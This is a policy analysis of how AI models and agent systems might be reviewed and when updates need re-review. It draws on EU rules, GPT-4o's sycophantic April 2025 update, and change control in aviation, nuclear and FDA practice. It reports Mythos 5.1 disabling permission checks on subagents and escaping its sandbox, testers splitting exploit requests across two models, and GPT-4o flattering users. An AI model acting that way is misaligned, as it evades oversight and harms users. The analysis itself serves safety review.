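Reactor applicants state conditions that the parts they leave out of a design must meet. A model developer could do the same for its customers' prompts and tools, such as requiring a person to approve every payment. A reviewer could then test prompts that meet the conditions and some that break them. The analogy is limited because a few ordinary-looking sentences can change how a chatbot behaves in ways that only testing reveals.

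### Systems of agents

De Mooy argues that review should eventually extend from the individual model to the system of agents it works in. These agents call one another, share memory, use tools and pass on permissions, and one agent's mistake can spread to the rest. Their actions can also affect the data used to train later models. She wants reviewers to examine what the whole system can reach and how its failures might spread. She also wants whoever assembles and deploys the system to be accountable, along with the developer of the weights.

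Some of Anthropic's own evidence supports her. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits for known vulnerabilities out of Fable 5.1. It never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions it got one by splitting the work into innocent-looking requests and having a second, less capable model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided, so the combination may have added little. But a reviewer who tested only Fable 5.1 would not have seen these exploits.

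Agents can also start other agents. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model had launched subagents with permission checks disabled. It seemed to do this to finish the user's task rather than for a purpose of its own. Reviewing the first agent's permissions would not have shown what the subagents could do.

The main objection is that nobody can list all the combinations. Suppose a company can choose among 10 models and give an agent any selection of 20 tools. That makes $10 \times 2^{20}$, or about 10.5 million, possible agents and more than 50 trillion pairs of agents, without counting differences in prompts. The list of tools isn't fixed either. When the ARC Prize Foundation gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program to predict how guards would move.

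A review can't test every combination, as the objection says, but it can set limits on what any of them may do. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the Drupal web publishing software, gives the example of a model that writes a command to delete a database. Whether the command runs depends on the agent's permissions and on what the computer, the network and the database allow. If a hospital's records system requires a person to approve every deletion, a reviewer can check that rule without knowing which agents will request deletions.

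The limits have to be outside the agents' control, given what Mythos 5.1 did with its subagents. Even then, they can fail. In an outside partner's test, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files it wasn't supposed to reach, though Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. So a reviewer should also run the system and attack it, concentrating on the most common combinations and those with access to the most sensitive data.

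De Mooy's proposal works best when one organisation, such as a bank or hospital, assembles the system and can be held accountable for it. It doesn't help much against attackers. The Trajectory Labs testers combined two models by copying material between them, and a criminal who did the same would not submit the combined system for review. For deliberate misuse, reviewers still have to assess the model itself, and they should assume that the attacker has other models as well.

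### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the product may not exist yet, and the developer won't control it when it does. The Drupal founder's essay lists what each party controls. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A repository such as Hugging Face controls what it displays about a model and which security checks it runs on the files. A company that builds a product on the model controls the product's data, tools and permissions, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it.

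The essay proposes giving each of them obligations that match their control, much as governments reduce drunk driving by regulating carmakers, drivers and bars separately. It would block publication only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, its author, who supports open weights, had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he thought one eventually would.

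This division of duties works well for accidents and careless products, since the company that connected a model to a payroll system can best limit what the model can do there. It works much less well against someone who downloads the weights to cause harm, because that person is both the product builder and the user. The essay accepts that the strongest argument for restricting a release is that it can't be undone.

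For open weights, the product "as shipped" is a file, perhaps with a recommended prompt and a classifier that people can ignore. The reviewer should test the weights with good tools and after a serious attempt to train the refusals away, because some of the people who download the file will do both. The reviewer should also leave a margin for better scaffolds. If someone discovers two years later that a couple of settings triple the model's success at a dangerous task, the developer can do very little, whereas the developer of a closed model could add a safeguard or stop offering it.

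### Configuration and product against the five requirements

| Requirement | Configuration | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Mostly, if the record includes the full text the model receives, the tools, the classifiers and any fallback model | Potentially the fullest description, but customers' prompts, users' memories and other companies' agents remain open-ended |
| Fixed during review | Yes on a sealed copy; no on the developer's live service, unless the developer freezes it | No: parts change while it is on sale, and different users meet different versions |
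| Identifiable | Yes, with hashes for the files and version numbers for the code and settings | Weakly: a name and a date may cover many configurations |
| Predictive of safety-relevant behaviour | Good for the configuration tested; unreliable for another scaffold or prompt | Good for ordinary use at the time of the test; poor for stolen weights and new combinations of agents |
| Subject to controlled change | Possible, if the developer controls every part and logs changes to surrounding code as well as to the prompt | Difficult: developers, customers and users can each change parts; nobody controls all the products built on open weights |

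A reviewer can't test every configuration of a product but could require the developer to list the ones it offers, including those for vetted customers. The most useful ones to test would be the one most people use, the one with the weakest safeguards that any customer can get, and one with the safeguards removed and the best scaffold the testers can build. The reviewer could then record the full configuration that produced each result, and use permissions and written conditions to limit the rest of the product.

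## When an updated model counts as a new one

Developers change their models' weights, prompts and safeguards many times after a review. After each change, someone has to decide whether the earlier findings still apply or whether the result is a new model that needs its own review. Aviation authorities face a similar question when a manufacturer alters a certified aircraft.

There are three ways to decide whether an updated model is a new one. Under a test of origin, two versions are the same model if they come from the same pre-training run. Under a test of effort, an update produces a new model if it uses enough extra training compute. Under a test of behaviour, the answer depends on how much the model's answers and actions have changed. The European Union applies the origin test to the company that made the model and the effort test to everyone else. Researchers working for the European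 Commission have proposed ways to measure behaviour.

### Origin

The European Commission defines a model very broadly in paragraph 23 of its guidelines on general-purpose models. It does so because a developer can distil a model into a smaller one, store its weights at lower precision (quantisation) or merge the weights of several versions, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider, or by someone acting on its behalf, is part of the same model, both before and after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, interprets this to mean that such work never creates a new model.

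A provider that updates a model still has to keep its documentation current and assess its systemic risks continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. Renaming an update doesn't remove these duties. Updates also add to the model's total compute, so a model pre-trained with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would cross the notification threshold if the provider later used $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for reinforcement learning.

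The total includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the provider throws away. It doesn't include compute used for safety tests or for training a larger "parent" model that the provider distils into a smaller one.

The rule also affects deadlines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission applies this extension to such a model's entire lifecycle. On that reading, a provider could release a model in July 2025, train it with reinforcement learning for another year, and sell the much more capable result in 2026 under the later deadline. This matters more now that the Commission can impose fines, a power it gained on 2 August 2026 according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

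Origin is usually easy to establish, because a large pre-training run is expensive and leaves records. It is harder to establish for a merged model, such as one made by averaging the weights of two models from different pre-training runs. The guidelines explain how to count such a model's compute, but paragraph 23 refers to a single run. The test also treats a model as new if the provider repeats its pre-training with slightly newer data, even if customers hardly notice a difference.

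For a safety reviewer, the main weakness of defining a model by its origin is that versions with the same origin can behave very differently. Under paragraph 23, the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy would be the same model as the version customers eventually received, and so would a "helpful-only" version. Their shared origin can establish who is responsible for all three, but a reviewer can't assume from it that a test result for one applies to another.

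### Effort

Under the AI Act, another company can turn a model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. According to the European Commission, the company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

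Suppose a developer trains a model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and someone then adds $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP of further training. The addition is 40% of the original compute, above the one-third threshold of $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If the original developer does the further training, the result is still the same model, with total training compute of $4.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If an unrelated company does the same training on a downloaded copy, the result counts as a new model, even though the two sets of weights could be identical.

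This makes sense for assigning responsibility. The original developer already has duties that last as long as the model does, so calling its update a new model would add little. The other company has no such duties unless the rule imposes them. The Commission also reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else will change the systemic risk. But treating the two companies differently makes the rule useless for deciding whether old test results still apply, because that depends on how the weights changed, not on who changed them.

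A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. However, if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company then has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If the modifying company doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the line at a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, one-thirtieth of the $10^{26}$ line in the example above. In that example, a company that adds $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would have a new model only if it didn't know the original compute and couldn't estimate it.

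Whether an updated model counts as new can also depend on who modified it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the European Commission would decide case by case who made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If one company modifies a model using 30% of the original compute, and a second company then adds the same amount, the modifications total 60%. On a plain reading, neither company has made a new model, because each contributed less than a third.

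The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a bigger model on a given amount of new data takes more compute, so an absolute threshold would have been harder on companies that modify big models. It accepts that few current modifications may reach a third of the original model's compute and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. But a modification can matter well below that threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, mentions cases in which institutions fine-tuned open-weight models and quickly and materially changed their capabilities, using fairly small datasets and far less than a third of the original compute.

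### How much cheap training can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure this on a common scale. They surveyed improvements that people make after a model's initial training, including fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and scaffolds. For each one they estimated a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute $C$ performs as well with the improvement as a model trained with a larger amount $C'$ performs without it, then

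$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means a developer would have needed five times the training compute to get the same score on that benchmark without the improvement. Most of the improvements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as pre-training. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Asking a model to reason step by step required no training and improved results on many benchmarks as much as training with over nine times the compute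 would, though producing answers took about ten times as much compute.

Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text used the most compute of any preparation in the survey, about 10% of the original training compute. It gave a gain of about 5 on science and technology benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics. Another company could have done any of the preparation in the survey without coming close to the EU's one-third threshold.

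Davidson and colleagues estimated these figures by comparing scores in other people's papers, without running their own experiments. The comparisons often gave only a lower limit, and the team doesn't have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains also tend to be narrow, whereas more pre-training improves a model broadly. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 at that task but none on many other language benchmarks.

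The survey is also from 2023. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so adding them again would gain much less, and large reinforcement learning runs probably use far more than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Changes that take little compute can still have large effects, as with the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody has worked out how much more training would have had the same effect, so the compute-equivalent gain from those settings is unknown.

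Adding a lot of compute can also achieve very little. Under the scaling law given earlier, with $b = 0.05$, spending a third more compute on ordinary pre-training removes only about 1.4% of the loss above the minimum. So an update that legally counts as a new model could behave almost like the old one, while an update that makes the model far more dangerous could fail to count as new. As with training plans, high compute use can justify a closer look at an update, but low compute use is no reason to skip it.

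### Behaviour

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose deciding whether a modified model is new by looking at how its behaviour changed. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. In one of their examples, a provider builds a new version from its own earlier model. Under paragraph 23, the new version always counts as the same model, but under a behavioural test it might count as a new one.

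The study offers two direct measures. The one it prefers compares capability profiles. Testers use tasks of increasing difficulty to estimate a model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains, then add up the changes between the original model and the altered one:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \left| C_{\text{original},i} - C_{\text{altered},i} \right|$$

If the distance between the original model and the altered one exceeds a chosen threshold, the altered model counts as new. Calculating the distance by adding the changes has the advantage that successive updates accumulate. If two updates both raise the same ability, the distance from the original to the final version is the sum of the two steps.

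Adding the changes can also hide a sharp rise in one ability. Suppose one update raises all four levels by 0.3 and another raises a single level by 1.2. Both have a distance of 1.2. The study also considers using only the largest change, which would give distances of 0.3 and 1.2. A safety reviewer might well prefer that, because a large jump in one ability is more likely to create a new danger than a slight improvement in all four.

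Even the largest change in a model's capability profile may be too coarse a measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles suit broad changes, not an update that makes a model better at a few specific tasks. They favour profiles because EU law defines general-purpose models by their wide range of abilities. But a reviewer worried about cyberattacks is concerned with a narrower set of abilities, and teaching a model to write browser exploits might barely change its general profile.

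Their other measure compares the two models' answers question by question. Two models can both score 80% on a test while getting different questions wrong, and their capability profiles could be the same. The measure, called CAPA, uses multiple-choice questions and the probability that each model gives to every option:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. With $k$ options per question, and average probabilities $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ on the correct option,

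$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{k-1}.$$

Suppose there are four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.8. Unrelated models would then agree about 65% of the time. If the two models agree 75% of the time, $\kappa$ is only about 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

This correction causes a problem when the purpose is to detect change. Imagine a model that gives the correct option a probability of exactly 0.8 on every question and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its observed agreement with an unchanged copy of itself is about 65%, the same as the chance level, so $\kappa$ is 0. The model's uncertainty makes the two identical copies look unrelated. A reviewer would therefore need to compare the updated model's score with the score that the original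 gets against its own copy, rather than apply one fixed threshold to every model.

CAPA also depends heavily on which questions are asked. A reviewer can use this to focus on a particular danger, but a developer that chose the questions could make an update look harmless. When a model's probabilities aren't available, testers can use its final answers instead, though these have less predictive power.

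Since direct testing takes time, Pacchiardi and colleagues also discuss substitutes, such as the compute, money or data that went into a modification. These are useful only if someone shows that they predict the change in behaviour, and the researchers propose an experiment to test this. For quantisation, for example, researchers could store the weights of several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure how far each model's capability profile moves, and check whether the number of bits predicts the distance. Compute would not be a useful substitute for quantisation because the process uses so little of it.

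The same amount of effort spent modifying a model is unlikely to always change its behaviour by the same amount. According to the study, adding knowledge or skills to a model is much harder than removing them. This is a safety concern because someone modifying a model may want to remove its trained refusals.

The study runs none of these experiments and sets no threshold, which it treats as a policy choice. It also excludes prompts, scaffolds and tools from the model, so Grok's prompt failures wouldn't count as changes to the model. Its most important gap is that it leaves propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, to future work. A model can acquire a propensity such as dishonesty or flattery without gaining or losing any ability.

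### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how all three tests can miss a serious change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

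By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give better ratings to a model that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

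OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.

The GPT-4o update was the same model by origin. OpenAI describes its updates as new post-training on a pre-trained base, and it had already released five major updates since GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. The EU's one-third rule wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI was the original provider. OpenAI didn't publish the compute it used, but a post-training update would probably have used well below a third of the original model's training compute anyway.

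Behavioural tests might also have missed the update, even though it changed the model's behaviour. The capability profile probably changed very little, given the good results on mathematics, coding and chat. CAPA's result would have depended on the questions, because a model can answer a science quiz as it did before while telling a user that a reckless plan is brilliant. To detect the change, reviewers would have had to include questions about such plans, and OpenAI had not included sycophancy in its release tests.

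OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and promised to treat issues such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions when they conflict with quantitative metrics. This response is sensible in this case, but it would be hard to turn into a legal trigger, because almost any update may seem slightly odd to somebody.

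The table applies the tests to this update and some other changes.

| Change | Origin | EU one-third rule | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Same model | Doesn't apply to the original provider | Obvious to users; probably a small change in capabilities |
| Original provider adds 40% more compute | Same model | Doesn't apply to the original provider | Has to be tested |
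| Another company adds 40% more compute | Same pre-training run | New model | Has to be tested |
| Another company trains away refusals with 0.1% of the compute | Same pre-training run | Not a new model | Large change in conduct; perhaps little change in capabilities |
| Original provider repeats pre-training on fresher data | New model | Doesn't apply to the original provider | May be small |
| Original provider stores the weights at lower precision | Same model | Doesn't apply to the original provider | Usually small, but has to be tested |

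### Duties to reassess

A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by asking whether the old safety argument still holds, rather than whether the model is new. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, mostly takes this approach. It covers only models with systemic risk. The AI Act also has a concept of "substantial modification", but that applies to high-risk AI systems.

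Under the code, one model can have many versions, with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards. When a developer assesses a risk, "the model" includes all the versions that together create that risk, particularly the most advanced, those with the fewest safeguards and those in wide use. When the developer compares two models, the term refers to a single version of each. This works better than one fixed definition because the developer remains responsible for all the versions but can't mix results from different ones to support a comparison.

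Signatories reassess their models at two levels, the lighter of which is a set of tests run at trigger points throughout a model's life. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider access for users, a larger reasoning budget or a new tool. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them in its safety framework.

Before first putting a model on the market, the developer also has to do a full assessment and write a Model Report, which explains why the risks are acceptable and what could make that explanation fail. It has to repeat the assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives several examples:

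- one of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come true;
- further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer have materially changed what the model can do or tends to do;
- people use the model in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong.

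In the last two examples, the model itself may not have changed, so a reviewer who relied only on a hash of the weights would have no reason to repeat the review.

A developer that makes the change deliberately and plans to release it has to finish the new assessment and report before release. It then gives the EU's AI Office the updated report, with a version number and a log of what changed, within five business days of approving it internally. In some cases the office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it gets an interim one without delay. A developer also has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will be on the market within a month.

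It's unclear whether these rules would have stopped the GPT-4o update. New post-training had changed the model's tendencies, but a signatory must act only if it has reasonable grounds to think its case on systemic risk no longer holds, and most of OpenAI's tests had looked fine. Sycophancy also may not have counted as a systemic risk. The code requires every signatory to consider "harmful manipulation", but it describes this as strategic distortion of what people believe or do, and GPT-4o mostly agreed with what users already thought. The code lists risks to public mental health only among the examples that a developer should consider.

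The code has a lighter regime for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer has to show, for a particular risk:

- that it foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- that the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error;
- that it knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially.

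A minor gain in capability may be disregarded if it doesn't materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies doesn't need an external evaluation for that risk, and one that qualifies for every identified risk doesn't need the six-monthly updates.

This is a reasonable way to spare a weaker or nearly identical model a full review. The reference model must usually have gone through the full assessment, which limits how far a developer can drift by comparing each version with the one before. But a model that was on the market before the code was published can serve as a reference without that assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The benchmark condition also needs a lot of data. AISI's ten attempts with each checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview were too few to establish a negligible difference, and lightweight benchmarks are even less likely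 to reveal a change in conduct. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* tells developers to leave a wide enough margin for measurement errors, but it doesn't set a number.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, uses looser wording. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act doesn't define "substantially", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is big enough. This lets the rule adapt as methods change, but if two companies made the same update, only one might have to report it. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so developers will probably face a similar question there from January 2027.

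Companies have also set their own numerical triggers. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full new assessment when a model became notably more capable in risky areas, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). Six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the old rule shows how a company can combine effort, behaviour and time. An improvement that took little compute but had a compute-equivalent gain of 5 in a risky area would have passed the fourfold threshold while remaining far below the EU's one-third threshold.

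The version an update is compared with matters as much as the size of the change that triggers a review. Suppose ten successive updates each raise a model's success rate at a cyberattack by two percentage points, from 30% to 50%. A tester would need about 8,400 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first update's effect, by the formula for comparing two checkpoints, and would probably find nothing with a normal budget. Detecting the combined effect of all ten, by comparing the tenth update with the version a reviewer last examined in full, would take only about 93 runs per version. A developer should therefore keep a working copy of the last fully reviewed configuration and compare each update with it, even if the previous version passed.

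## Approving future changes in advance

Certified aircraft and reactors change throughout their lives. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and fifty years later it certified the 737 MAX as the twelfth derivative of the same aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A design has to stay fixed only during the review. Afterwards, regulators sort changes by rules they wrote beforehand. A manufacturer or operator makes some changes on its own authority, asks permission for others, and in a few cases has to start the review again. An AI developer and a reviewer could agree on similar rules before a model's release, so they don't have to argue after every update about whether the result is a new model.

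### How aviation and nuclear rules sort changes

*Changes to Type Certificates*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), divides changes to an aircraft's type design into minor and major. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A minor change can go ahead under a method the FAA accepts, before the FAA receives any data about it. For a major change, the applicant must supply the data and show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules.

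The FAA also decides whether a change is "significant", which determines whether the applicant must meet current safety rules or may use older ones. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* sets the highest threshold, requiring a new certificate if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning.

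People in the industry have argued about these categories for years. According to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010), a trade association of parts makers complained that the FAA's draft guidance on telling minor changes from major ones added uncertainty. Small changes also add up. In a 1997 proposal, the FAA noted that a series of changes under one amended certificate could produce a substantially different aircraft.

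The FAA now considers each design change together with all relevant earlier ones. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends that the agency compare the finished product with a "reference type design" when deciding whether an aircraft needs a new certificate. Comparing each AI model update with the last fully reviewed version follows the same principle.

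Reactor operators can make many changes without asking first. Under the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, known as section 50.59, an operator may alter the plant or its procedures without the NRC's prior approval if the licence's technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. Approval is necessary if the change would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the plant's safety report already covers, or in the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction (four criteria);
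- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation that the safety report used.

The last criterion stops an operator from making a change look safe by switching to a more lenient calculation. An operator can still alter part of an approved method if the results are conservative or essentially the same.

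The operator applies the criteria itself. It has to write down why each change needed no approval, keep the records, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The operator compares each new change with the safety report, including changes it has already made under the rule. On a plain reading, a long series of minimal increases could add up, because each one is measured from the last.

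NRC staff (1997) judged that this approach had given operators flexibility and preserved safety where they applied it properly. The agency was assessing its own rule, and most of the current criteria date from 1999, but the staff had more than 30 years of experience.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, which affected its handling near a stall. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

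In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new would bring "greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that the description was technically accurate, but argues that it obscured the fact that no commercial aircraft had used MCAS before.

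At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds in conditions that airliners don't normally meet. In March 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near stalls at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the pilot did.

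An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the preliminary safety assessment and the certification plans still didn't describe the expansion to lower speeds. The FAA had originally kept approval of the stabiliser's safety analysis for itself, but handed it to Boeing in December 2016, three months before certifying the aircraft.

MCAS relied on a single sensor. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

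Boeing disputes part of this account, saying that it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version during flight tests. Democratic staff wrote the House report, though much of its evidence on the redesign comes from Boeing's own documents. According to the report, a draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules.

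If that draft was right, a manufacturer could follow the rules while the safety assessment described a much weaker system than the one on the aircraft. The name "addition to Speed Trim" stayed accurate when MCAS's limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so anyone who classified the change by name would have missed the increase. A rule requiring a new assessment whenever the limit exceeded 0.6 degrees would have caught it. AI developers can also choose reassuring names, for example by describing a mode that lets a model work unsupervised for a day as an extension of an existing coding tool.

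The limit on MCAS also applied to each activation rather than to the total. On the Lion Air flight, the first of the two that crashed, MCAS activated more than 20 times. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, used on a military tanker, could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

### The FDA's change control plans

To handle frequent updates to AI software for medical devices, the FDA proposed a predetermined change control plan in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, according to the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

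The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, the description might say that the manufacturer will retrain the software every quarter on scans from two new types of scanner. The protocol would specify where the scans come from, which ones the manufacturer will keep out of training and use for testing, and what result the new version must achieve, such as finding 95% of bleeds on each type of scanner. The impact assessment would consider what could go wrong, such as the retrained software raising more false alarms on the old scanners.

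The FDA wants a plan to cover a limited number of specific modifications, so the manufacturer does not get general permission to improve the device (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). The manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly, and a departure from it requires a new submission (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA therefore makes its decision early, while the manufacturer can still choose a safer protocol, and doesn't have to judge every retrained version.

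### Pre-determined changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then repeat the assessment. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider pre-determined and documented in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

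The FDA examines a change control plan before authorising it. Under the AI Act, providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most of the listed high-risk uses, so an outsider may never question a plan that is too broad. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A recruitment company that wrote "periodic retraining on new applications" into its assessment could retrain its system many times without a new assessment, even if each version treated older applicants a little worse. The limits in the risk assessment would have to prevent this gradual worsening.

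European regulators have little experience with these rules. High-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classifies by use, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

An approved change can also cause problems in other companies' systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses that score to suggest how much anaesthetic to give, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The company behind the first system makes it more accurate by recalibrating it under an approved plan. The distribution of scores now differs from the one the other companies used to test their systems, so the alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. A frontier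 model has thousands of customers whose systems could be affected in the same way.

### A worked plan for a frontier model

No regulator has approved a change control plan for a frontier model. The hypothetical plan below sorts changes into three classes. For a *free* change, the developer records it and its test results in a log. For a *notify* change, the developer sends the reviewer a written evaluation and the test results five working days before release, and the reviewer can object. For a *review again* change, the developer can't release the new version until the reviewer has finished. Each change is compared with the last configuration the reviewer examined in full, and the numbers are illustrative.

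| Item | Free | Notify | Review again |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Edits outside a marked set of safety instructions | Rewording of a safety instruction | Removal of a safety instruction |
| Tools | Repairs that leave permissions unchanged | A new tool that can only read, or that needs a person's approval for each action | A new tool that can send messages, spend money, delete data or start other agents without approval |
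| Reasoning budget for a whole task | Up to the reviewed maximum | Up to twice the maximum | More than twice the maximum |
| Further training | None | Up to 0.1% of the original training compute in total, with no training on hacking or dangerous biology | Anything else |
| Classifiers and access | Stricter settings | A retrained classifier that catches at least as many test attacks | Looser settings or wider access to restricted capabilities |
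| Tests and limits in the plan | Additional tests | None | Removal or replacement of a test; any change to a limit |

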